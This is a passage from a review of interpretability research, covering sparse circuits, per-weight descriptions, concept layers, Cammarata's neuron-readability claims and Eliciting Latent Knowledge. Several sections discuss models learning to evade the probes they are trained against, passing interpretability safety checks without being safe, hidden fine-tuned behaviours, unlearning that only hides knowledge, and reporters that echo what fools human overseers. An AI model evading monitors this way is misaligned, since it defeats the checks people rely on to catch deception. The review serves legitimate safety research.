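where c sets the penalty for a larger circuit. The circuit has to reach a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right continuation. The number of connections left in the circuit, averaged over the tasks, is the measure of readability.

When a sparse and a dense model had about the same pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller.

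### How the model closes a string

In the line `print("hello")`, the model has to close the string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. The tokeniser treats the opening bracket and quotation mark as one token, and does the same for the closing pair. Gao and colleagues found this mechanism:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening token. One detects a double quotation mark and the other a single one.
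2. Through these neurons, the layer writes two numbers to the residual stream. The number in position 985 is positive for either mark, so it records that a string starts here. The number in position 460 is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. A later attention head uses the first number as its key, which makes the tokens that follow attend to the opening mark. It uses the second number as its value, which is what it copies from there.
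4. When the string is about to end, the head writes the copied value to the residual stream. Its sign determines whether the model predicts a double or a single mark.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An attention head normally calculates a query for each token, which influences where that token attends, but in this account the query is constant. To check this, the researchers fixed the query at one value across all the training text, which raised the loss by 0.000026 per token. Switching off the head's output raised the loss by 0.000147, so a constant query preserves most of the head's effect on the loss.

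The main components also have 32 connections that this circuit doesn't use, and only some of the nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text. So we can understand how the model closes strings without knowing everything these components do.

### Predicting mistakes

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one square bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list.

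Suppose the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere. After 10 tokens, a nested list with two open brackets has an average of 0.2, and a flat list with one has an average of 0.1. But after 20 tokens, the nested list's average also falls to 0.1, so the model should mistake it for a flat list. An unmatched open bracket in an earlier comment should make the model mistake a flat list for a nested one.

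Gao and colleagues tried both tricks on the complete model, and both worked. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar capability. These results are better evidence than a plausible description of the circuit, because the researchers predicted the mistakes from the mechanism before looking for them.

The researchers also ran the two basic ablation tests. The model still did the tasks when they fixed everything outside the circuits at its average value, and did them badly when they removed only the circuits. But they studied only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The third, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, was only partly understandable. Across all 20 tasks, the average circuit has hundreds or thousands of connections, compared with nine for the circuit that closes a string.

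### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiments on models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only some of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

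But the method for finding circuits could also find ones that the model doesn't use. In one test, the method searched for a circuit that predicted "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, in sentences where the right word was "he" or "she". The model had no reason to learn this, but the method still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this correctly more than 95 percent of the time. The real task needed about ten nodes.

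Another task used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". A model could use the first name's gender, or take a shortcut and choose the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second name's. Both methods give the right answer when the two names differ in gender, as they did in every example Drori used to find the circuits. When the names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81 percent of the time, so it couldn't have relied on the shortcut alone. Drori searched for the circuit 100 times from different random starts, and 77 of the searches reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits got nearly every same-gender prompt wrong because they contained only the shortcut.

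Drori concludes that the search for circuits is flawed, but takes no position on sparse training itself. Most of these tests set the switched-off nodes to zero rather than to their average, which gave smaller circuits. Drori suspects that averages would have given more faithful circuits, but required about 100 nodes for choosing between "he" and "she".

A commenter on the post explains that because the search is free to remove any combination of nodes, it can wrongly remove two that matter but have opposite effects, and still get the right answer. The commenter suggests switching off random or deliberately harmful combinations of the nodes outside the circuit instead. This is similar to the worst-case assumption in the compact proofs by Gross and colleagues, where effects that happen to cancel out can't improve the result.

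Gao and colleagues had acknowledged part of the problem. Their early results showed that it was much harder for circuits to pass a stricter test, in which each node outside the circuit takes a value from some other piece of text instead of its average. The 16-fold difference is therefore good evidence that smaller circuits can do the tasks, but weaker evidence that the model uses those circuits to do them.

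### The trade-off between sparsity and loss

Gao and colleagues also measured the drawbacks of sparsity. They trained models with between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights, and varied the total number of weights, including zeros.

| Change | Pretraining loss | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total size | rises | shrinks |
| Larger total size, same number of nonzero weights | falls | shrinks |
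| More training text | falls | generally grows |

The first row shows a trade-off between prediction and readability for a given model size, the kind of trade-off that Rudin disputed for tabular data. The second row shows that a larger network with a greater share of its weights set to zero can do better on both. The larger size gives training many more possible connections to select from. For example, recording the positions of a million nonzero weights takes about 4.7 bits per weight when there are ten million possible positions and 11.4 bits when there are a billion. Each neuron also has fewer connections, which makes it easier to follow.

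The third row, which Gao and colleagues mention only in an appendix, is less encouraging. Longer training makes a model more capable without making it larger, but here it also made the circuits less compact. This is evidence against a simple rule that more capable models are easier to read.

A larger network takes more computing to train, even if it has the same number of nonzero weights. Graphics chips are fastest when they multiply complete blocks of numbers, including the zeros. On one widely used chip, the circuits specialised for multiplying these blocks do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip does about 60 trillion. Without special software, a model with ten million nonzero weights out of a billion therefore takes about as much computing to train as an ordinary model with a billion weights.

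Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as a dense model of comparable capability. If the dense model cost $1 million to train, the sparse one would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. Better software could narrow this gap, but the researchers think some of it would remain, because even a chip made for sparse models would need extra space to route each weight separately.

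Researchers who trained sparse models found it hard to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. For comparison, GPT-2 XL has about 1.5 billion weights. They hope to build readable models at the level of GPT-3, but they don't expect sparse training to produce a frontier model. They also accept that stronger models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

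One way to avoid this drawback is to use a small sparse model to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, together with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. They then changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark from double to single and translated the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar experiment on another task worked less well, and the dense model had only four layers, so it is unclear whether this would work for a large model.

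### Describing one weight at a time

A circuit describes what some components do in one task, but each of its weights may do something else in other tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to describe what single weights do across all the text a model was meant to handle.

They set one MLP weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes short Python functions that try to pick out those places, and the researchers keep the best of about 100. To test a function f, they restore the weight only where f is true and calculate

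recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L_off − L₀)

L₀ is the loss of the intact model, L_off the loss with the weight off everywhere, and L_f the loss with the weight on only where f is true. A recovery of 1 means the weight matters only where f is true. Restoring the weight where f is true must recover at least 75 percent of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else may recover at most 25 percent. The function f must also be false for at least half of the tokens, because otherwise a function that is always true would pass the first test.

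One weight in the OpenAI model matters for the words "import" and "from". Turning it off raises the loss by 0.00042. Restoring the weight only on those two words removes the whole increase, while restoring it on every other word removes none.

| Model | Weights that pass on one new sample of text | Weights that pass reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
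| Drori's dense model, same design | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an abstract for the machine learning conference ICML, gives ranges of 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones. These ranges match the results of the easier test. The stricter test gives lower percentages but a larger contrast, about six to one between Drori's two models.

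The ranking is more reliable than the percentages, which changed by up to about 30 points depending on which language model wrote the functions. The method also can't recognise some kinds of meaning. A Python function that looks at nearby tokens can detect the word "import", but can't easily tell whether a phrase refers to a person, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim regard their figures as a lower bound. On the other hand, the method identifies when a weight matters but not what it does in those cases. In a dense model, almost no single weight has a large effect on its own, so the dense model's low score shows that individual weights are the wrong unit for reading it, but groups of weights might still be readable.

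### A layer of named concepts

Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, a company that puts readability at a different point in the network. Their language model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion weights and a concept layer just before the step that produces the output. The layer splits the model's final internal state, h, into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The part k is a weighted sum of directions for more than 33,000 known concepts, each with a name and description. The part u is the same kind of sum for a much larger number of unknown concepts, which have no names. The remainder, ε, is whatever the other two leave out. The model's score for each possible next token is a sum of contributions from these same parts. For example, "goal" might get 3 points from a football concept, 1.5 from unknown concepts and 0.5 from the remainder, for a total of 5. A person can then calculate, before switching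 off the football concept, that the score will fall to 2.

To teach the model these concepts, the company needed labels for its training text. It first had a language model tag 44 million short passages, which gave 14 million different tags. It grouped these into the list of concepts and trained a smaller network to label the rest of the training text, about 1.5 trillion tokens in all. The labels apply to whole passages, so training gives the model credit if the concept appears at any of the tokens it has to predict in a passage. The formula for this is

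1 − Π(1 − pₜ)

where pₜ is the concept's estimated probability at token t. Three tokens at 0.5 each, for instance, give the passage a probability of 0.875.

In a small study, people rated how well various names fitted the words most characteristic of a concept, without knowing where the names came from. The company's machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for similar but wrong names. So the names in the list generally make sense to people, but the study didn't test whether the model uses the concepts as their names suggest.

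To measure how the concept layer affects performance, Madsen and colleagues trained two types of language model, each with and without the layer. One type predicts the next token in the usual way. The other, which Steerling uses, learns to fill in hidden tokens and writes a block of text at a time. They varied the amount of computing by a factor of about 1,000. They report that the layer has a small, fixed effect on the exponents of the scaling laws and that the performance penalty doesn't grow with scale. The layer makes up 4 percent of the model at 8 billion weights, and they expect this to fall below 1 percent in models of frontier size.

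They fitted the results of the small models to a standard formula,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters on the right are constants. The formula predicted Steerling's loss to within 0.11. An error of that size corresponds to a difference of roughly a tenth in the typical probability of the right token, so a small extra cost at this scale could go unnoticed.

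On benchmarks, Steerling came within about 10 percent of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing. This result shows that a model with a concept layer can be useful, but not how much the layer lowers performance, because the other models also differ from Steerling in data and design.

### Whether the metrics measure understanding

Madsen and colleagues also report that four measures of readability improve with more computing, for both types of model.

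| What improves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The model predicts the labelled concepts more accurately | How the earlier layers recognise the concepts |
| It separates known from unknown concepts more cleanly | What the unknown concepts mean |
| More of each prediction passes through concepts and less through the remainder | Whether the names cover everything the concepts carry |
| The words that a concept promotes fit its name better | What the concept does in rare cases |

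Training directly rewards some of these improvements. The model gets credit for predicting the concept labels, which a larger model should do better, just as it predicts text better. Training also randomly weakens the remainder, which pushes the model to rely on concepts. So although the findings seem to support the view that stronger models are clearer, these improvements provide much less evidence about models trained in the ordinary way.

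The exact sum isn't evidence of understanding either. The remainder is whatever the concepts leave out, so the three parts would add up to h even if all the concepts were meaningless. This is one reason Madsen and colleagues discourage the model from using the remainder. A prediction can also avoid the remainder by passing through an unknown concept, but people can't read that prediction until someone works out what the concept represents.

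The larger limit is that all four measures concern the concept layer. Suppose Steerling recommends a medicine, and the layer shows strong contributions from "cardiology" and "drug interactions". A doctor would learn which subjects influenced the wording, but not whether the model had compared the right two drugs, because any comparison happens in the ordinary transformer layers below. Rudin's bird classifier has the same limit, since people can inspect only its last step. Madsen and colleagues explicitly don't claim that the entire model is understandable. Their guarantee covers particular questions, such as how much a named concept contributed to a token.

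Guide Labs built the model, designed the measures and ran the tests. It has a commercial interest in the result, and a language model did some of the judging, so independent tests would be especially useful.

Steerling's small penalty and the sparse models' large one are hard to compare because the two approaches make different things readable. In the sparse model, researchers followed a simple calculation from the opening quotation mark to the closing one. Steerling provides names for some of the influences on a much more capable model's output, but most of that model's computation remains as hard to read as before.

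### Using interpretability to guide training

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes that developers read what a model is about to learn from each example and decide which parts to keep. It illustrates this with texts that solve simple mathematics problems in the style of a pirate. Ordinary training on them improves the model's mathematics but also makes it talk like a pirate.

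Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to separate the two lessons. For each feature, it calculates roughly

feature's activation × (feature's direction · gradient)

and averages the result over the text. The gradient indicates how a change in the model's activations would affect its error, so a result far from zero suggests that the example would change the model's use of that feature. A developer could then keep the change to the mathematics features and reject the change to the pirate ones. It isn't enough to delete the pirate direction from the update, because training then finds another way to represent the same style. Goodfire says other algorithms avoid this, but admits that its current methods work mainly for fairly simple behaviours.

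This difficulty is one case of a broader objection to using a reading tool in training. Suppose a probe detects when a model is making something up, and training penalises the model whenever the probe responds. The model can reduce the penalty by making fewer things up, or by changing its internal representation so that the probe no longer detects it. The second change may be easier to learn, and it leaves developers with a model that still makes things up and a probe that can't detect it.

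Goodfire accepts that simple versions of the method fail in this way. In its work on false statements, it kept a frozen copy of the original model and ran the probe on that copy while the copy read the new model's answers. Training can't change the frozen copy, so the new model can't earn reward by changing its own representations to evade the probe. Goodfire reports that the new model made fewer false statements, that the method held up over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe still worked on the new model. The result is promising, but it concerns one behaviour, and the new model could still learn to write false statements that the frozen copy fails to recognise.

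The remaining objection is that an interpretability tool loses some of its independence as a test once developers train against it. Amodei wants to use interpretability as an independent check on whether training has produced a safe model, but a model trained against the tool may learn to pass that check without being safe. Goodfire suggests using one set of tools in training and keeping another for the test, which would help if the tools make different mistakes. But a probe and a sparse autoencoder both rely on directions in the same activations, so a model that learned to evade one might also evade the other.

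## October 2026: The claim that ordinary large networks are already readable

Developers train sparse models and add concept layers because they believe ordinary networks are hard to read. In an essay of 15 October 2026, Cammarata argues that this belief rests largely on misread evidence. He helped to produce that evidence himself, as a co-author of "Zoom In" and as the person who started OpenAI's project to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

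1. Networks learn by grouping similar things together, and rarely if ever by packing unrelated things into the same neurons.
2. Researchers can therefore study a network's own neurons and circuits, without first training a sparse autoencoder to untangle them.
3. With current models and tools, this works much better than most people expect.
4. Each part of a network that researchers understand makes the rest easier to understand.
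5. **Thus:** interpretability may be far more tractable than people thought, possibly soon.

Cammarata labels the conclusion highly speculative. The first step matters most because it determines how much a person learns from understanding part of a neuron. If a neuron's meanings are similar, understanding the clearest one helps a person understand the others. But if the network combines unrelated meanings because they rarely occur together, many other combinations would have worked almost as well, so knowing one meaning doesn't help a person work out the rest.

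### Cats, cars and V shapes

The best-known evidence for arbitrary packing is InceptionV1's neuron 4e:55, which responds to both cats and cars. Cammarata had seen the images that activate it hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might have in common. He decided it was a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. A bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner also activate it, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds V-shaped flames. Round shapes inhibit the neuron.

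The extra images are the best part of this evidence, because nobody who thought of the neuron as a cat-and-car detector would have expected them. But Cammarata looked for a common property after seeing images that activate the neuron, and people who look hard enough can usually find one. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball invents a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, then suggests that Italy manufactures all of them. He uses the example to show how a network might group things in ways that people don't, but it also shows how easy it is to explain almost any list. A fairer test would use new images chosen from the description alone, including some for which the two accounts make different predictions, such as a plain V on a white background and a round-faced cat.

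Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. The revised claim is more modest because "V shape" no longer replaces the old description. Whether the neuron has one meaning or two then depends on how the rest of the network uses it.

That is close to how Cammarata now thinks of neurons in general. He used to expect each one to match a noun, but Hyperdimensional quotes him as saying he now sees them "more as control flow", the part of a program that determines which instructions run next. He asks what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out. He reports that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons for poses that cars, dogs and other objects share. Later layers could use these neurons by combining them with others. For example, a V shape could activate a cat detector when it appears with fur, or a car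 detector when it appears with headlights.

Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that "Zoom In" used to introduce superposition. In this circuit, a car feature in one layer of InceptionV1 seems to spread into several dog neurons in the next. He and Chris Olah found it in 2019 and concluded that the network was storing the car across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. That would require a later neuron that detects this combination of dog neurons, and Cammarata now reports that there isn't one. He knows of no other published circuit with this structure.

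This argument is stronger than the one about V shapes because anyone can check the weights, but it concerns only one circuit in a vision model. In the Pythia language models, a probe could detect the phrase "social security" from a combination of polysemantic neurons. If later layers also use that combination, it would come close to the second example that Cammarata says is missing.

### Redesigning the last layer

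When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata attributes this to the architecture, which he thinks made the later layers overflow, and to weak interpretability tools, which made those layers look even less coherent. Developers have since improved the design of such networks to help deep layers learn, without trying to make the networks readable. Cammarata reports that with these improvements, and the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret.

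This comparison is better controlled than the one behind Olah's curve, in which the dataset and the network changed together. But the size of the effect depends on what counts as easy to interpret. In the human study by Zimmermann and colleagues, participants did slightly worse on two newer designs than on the original InceptionV1. Both findings could be right, because that study sampled units throughout each network, so an improvement in the last layer would barely have changed the average.

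Anyone repeating the comparison also needs the right copy of the network. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), which applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers, notes that a widely available copy had small differences in one normalisation step (which rescales activations) that significantly changed how the model behaved.

Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable throughout. In a small version, one neuron might cover many kinds of car, and in larger versions that neuron splits into neurons for specific cars. On his account, a network with too few neurons represents broader concepts. This is its clearest difference from the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, in which each neuron in such a network represents several unrelated features.

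But the toy models predict packing only when there are many useful features that are each rarely present. An ImageNet classifier has to distinguish 1,000 kinds of object, and a small network may do this fairly well with broad concepts. A language model benefits from storing a huge number of names and facts, many of which have no useful broader version. A classifier that can't distinguish two sports cars can still answer "sports car", but the typical date of birth for similar people is little help in giving a particular person's. The vision experiments are therefore good evidence against the idea that every shortage of neurons leads to arbitrary packing, but much weaker evidence about language models.

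### How a neuron gets its offshoots

Cammarata's alternative explanation for neurons with several meanings is recursive generalization, in which a neuron grows offshoots into related meanings during training, and these can grow offshoots of their own. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A person who saw only the finished neuron would probably call it polysemantic, but someone who had watched it develop could see how one meaning led to the next. Cammarata and his colleagues suggested the idea in 2021, before he had watched neurons grow over training.

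Some neurons look inconsistent only because people misread their inputs. In a frontier language model, Cammarata found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded strings in web addresses. When he decoded the strings, he found "pr" words. He thinks people often call a neuron polysemantic only because they haven't found a good explanation for it yet. The tools may be poor, or the network may have learned badly. He accepts that superposition could also be the reason, but thinks it is rare enough to ignore in practice.

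Recursive generalization needs some limit, because a chain of reasonable steps can lead almost anywhere. It takes two steps to get from "iy" to "do it yourself", and a few more would reach hammers, carpenters and the New Testament. If any such chain counts as a single growing concept, no neuron could be evidence against the hypothesis.

Cammarata's claim can be tested by tracking the order in which neurons acquire meanings during training. If he is right, each new meaning should be close to one the neuron already has, whereas if meanings are packed together arbitrarily, a new one could be unrelated to the rest. He retrained InceptionV1 with its original design, followed the least readable neurons he could find, and saw them take on meanings close to their existing ones. A blind test would be more convincing. Researchers could record new meanings as they appear, show people only the earlier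 meanings of several neurons, and count how often they match each new meaning to the right neuron.

### From 1.7 percent to 90 percent

Neurons in most current language models can produce large negative activations as well as large positive ones. A neuron of this kind calculates two weighted sums of the residual stream, a gate g and a second value u. Its activation is

SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

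SiLU leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero. With g = 3 and u = 2, the activation is 5.7. With g = 3 and u = −2, it is −5.7, so the neuron subtracts its vector from the residual stream instead of adding it. The positive and negative sides of the activation are the neuron's poles, and different inputs can trigger each one.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3. The Hindustan Times also reports a figure for GPT-2 XL that he reached using modern AI tools.

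| Model and year of the estimate | What the researchers examined | What counts as readable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | all 307,200 neurons | GPT-4's description captures more than half of the variance in activation | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 neurons chosen at random | the neuron has one main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | neuron poles | the pole has one main job | about 90% |

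The first two rows describe the same network, so the fortyfold difference between them comes entirely from the tools and the criterion and shouldn't be read as a fortyfold improvement. The random choice of 500 neurons accounts for an error of only about four percentage points either way, but the choice of criterion can change the result far more.

A hypothetical neuron might fire at 10 on one token in a thousand, always for the Titanic, and at 3 on one token in fifty, for sea voyages in general. Its main meaning is the Titanic, but over ordinary text that description has a correlation of only 0.60 with the neuron's activations and captures 36 percent of the variance, because the weak firings are so much more common. The neuron would count as unreadable by the 2023 criterion and readable by the 2026 one, even though nobody understood it any better. To measure the effect of better tools alone,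 researchers would have to judge the old and new descriptions of the same neurons by one criterion.

The rise from 70 to 90 percent fits Cammarata's claim that larger models have narrower and clearer neurons, but the first figure is for neurons and the second is for poles. If 90 percent of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles have one main job in only 81 percent of neurons. Even in those neurons, the two jobs may be unrelated.

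Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend heavily on the choice of thresholds, particularly on whether weak activations count. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people related to him, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Faulty tools can also make a neuron seem less readable than it is. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated functions because it was often detecting that the word "boat" came next, and the tool covered only the preceding text. In sets he examined more closely, about 97 percent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he counted only strong activations, but these samples were small. He doesn't think a single score is very important, and kept the figures because early reviewers wanted at least a rough number.

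### What the critics dispute

Some readers were ecstatic about the essay, and an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon thought people might remember it as a major moment in scientific history. Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. According to a post by Evžen Wybitul, Leo Gao was among those who thought it was fine but nothing more. In December 2025 Gao had proposed judging progress by whether researchers find small circuits that perform a task, and a collection of neuron descriptions doesn't meet that standard by itself.

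IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. Nanda has a point, because even if training connected "iy" to "do it yourself", the two are different inputs, and someone who sees only that the neuron fired can't tell which one is present.

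Cammarata had anticipated some of this. He thinks where researchers draw the line around "one thing" matters little compared with why things share a neuron. If a neuron has two or three related meanings, he would treat it as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. This seems reasonable for learning how a network works, but it is less reassuring if the neuron is to be used as an alarm, because a harmless related meaning could set it off.

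Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises further objections from an article in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

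Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent don't directly conflict, because people could know what most neurons mainly do and still understand very little about how those neurons work together. Hilton's colleagues want explanations that let them calculate how often a network will do something catastrophic, and a list of what each neuron responds to isn't enough for that.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for many years, answered with a parable and didn't accept Cammarata's conclusions. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far. He said the news had limits and wasn't a full solution, and that it was still an open question how important combinations of neurons are.

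Potts's complaint was fair in October, when the figures for language models came from preliminary audits with no accompanying technical paper. Head Topics reports that Steven Boykey Sidley, a visiting professor at Rhodes University in South Africa, also warned that the work had not been peer-reviewed.

### The November experiments

On 10 November 2026, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published a companion paper with more rigorous tests. Cammarata had promised it would cover Kimi K3 in more detail, but its main results are for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a far smaller model.

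The researchers focused on what a neuron does rather than what activates it. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one whose effects far outweighed the rest. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, a more careful position than the essay's title suggests.

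One of their examples is a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for "tornado". The link could be that Colorado has tornadoes, or that both words end in "ado". It would be unwise to treat either explanation as confirmed until someone has traced how the neuron acquired the "tornado" mode.

Liu and colleagues also divide a neuron's behaviour into parts, but they describe polysemanticity as widespread. The two groups may disagree less about how neurons behave than about how much the smaller parts matter. Liu and colleagues measured how well the parts predict when a neuron fires, while Tigges and colleagues concluded that one mode dominates by looking at effects on the model's output. A smaller part can help predict when a neuron fires and still have little effect on the output.

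Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. In one test, a language model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time when the alternatives were random text. That is less impressive than it sounds if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose it fires in one passage in a thousand, and the predictions are 95 percent accurate both when it fires and when it doesn't. Among 100,000 passages, the model would correctly identify 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires, but would also pick out 4,995 in which it doesn't, so about 98 percent of its predictions that the neuron would fire would be wrong.

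A harder test was to simulate the neuron. The researchers switched it off, which damages the model's predictions, and then replaced its strong activations with ones that a language model had predicted from the description. This undid 73 percent of the damage that a perfect replacement would have undone, measured by the model's loss.

This result answers one of the main criticisms of the 2023 descriptions, since Huang and colleagues had found no evidence that the neurons they tested played the causal role the descriptions implied. It still leaves about a quarter of the effect unexplained, and it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues think neurons matter most at strong activations, and report that they exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of activation or below the 3rd.

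The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. An agent would find this hard if its description had missed what drives the neuron. But the test doesn't show whether the neuron has a second meaning, because the agent needs only one reliable way to activate it.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results, so evidence from other organisations is especially valuable. Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Goodfire had been in talks with OpenAI about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

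On 23 November, Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic reported using the J-lens to work out which words a neuron's output vector promotes. They tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Researchers may therefore not need new descriptions for every layer.

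The 1 percent figure concerns outputs, so it is consistent with neurons firing on unrelated inputs. The neuron that adds "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel would look polysemantic to someone reading only its inputs, and an existing automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap's result is good evidence that many neurons are easier to understand than their inputs suggest, but people still need the inputs to know when a neuron will activate.

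The results on facts are more mixed. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a fact has no single location. But those neurons generally represent related concepts, so a person could recognise what most of them stand for, though they would have to examine many.

In a second post, Shone and Dunlap tried using neurons for safety work. Neurons chosen without extra training or labelled examples detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. DeepMind had found a similar gap between dictionary features and probes. For changing a model's behaviour, neurons worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model through further training.

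Shone and Dunlap also studied "unlearning", training a model to forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and studying individual neurons helped show how they hide it. A test of the model's answers could easily miss this useful finding, which doesn't depend on understanding the whole network.

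### From neurons to computations

Even if researchers had an accurate description of every neuron, they would still have to work out how the neurons produce an answer. In the modular addition network, simple formulas described most of the neurons, but no one could tell from a single neuron's formula that the network is adding. Nanda makes the same point about Cammarata's essay, because he thinks a full understanding has to explain how neurons connect to form circuits.

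A small share of unclear neurons can also matter a great deal in a circuit that uses many neurons. Suppose a circuit uses 20 poles, each with an independent 90 percent chance of having one main job. The chance that all 20 do is 12 percent, or 54 percent with Cammarata's more favourable figure of 97 percent. A circuit may still be readable with a few unclear neurons, but someone who wants to rule out a dangerous behaviour can't assume that the unclear ones are harmless.

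The number of neurons is another obstacle. According to the unreviewed post on Google's Gemma 3 models, the largest model needs about 286,000 neurons for each token. At one second per neuron, a person would take 79 hours to go through the neurons for a single token. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, possibly because each neuron is more specialized, but a reader still has to go through all the neurons in that share. Descriptions of neurons also leave out the model's attention mechanism.

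In response to the problem of scale, Cammarata compares interpretability to a jigsaw or a crossword, in which each solved part constrains the rest, and he expects AI agents to do much of the work. On this view, it may be easier to understand a whole network than to search it for one vague property such as deception. He suspects that deceptive behaviour depends on finer building blocks, which researchers will recognise only after examining the parts around them.

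This could be right, but a wrong answer in a crossword also constrains its neighbours, and several wrong answers can fit together for a while. Agents that rely on each other's descriptions of neurons could repeat a mistake across a whole region of the network. Researchers can guard against this by using the descriptions to predict something new about the complete model, as Gao and colleagues did when they predicted their sparse model's mistakes on long lists. Successful predictions about ordinary large models would be much stronger evidence for Cammarata's hypothesis than naming a larger share of their neurons.

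## 2021–2026: Whether people can check reasoning better than their own

Even if researchers could accurately describe every neuron and circuit in a network, they might still be unable to judge its reasoning. The network might use concepts that no person has, even if other strong models share them, so an accurate description would mean little to people. Or each step might be easy to follow, but the argument might have millions of steps.

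### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center made this concern precise in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor may have to represent the theft in its activations, but the forecast would show a diamond that looks safe.

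Developers could train a second network, the reporter, to read those activations and answer the question "Is the diamond still there?", using cases in which people know the answer. But a reporter that translates what the predictor represents would do no better on these cases than one that answers with whatever a person would believe after watching the video. The two disagree only when the cameras fool people. If such a case got into the training data, a person would probably label it wrongly, and training would reward the reporter that gave the same wrong answer.

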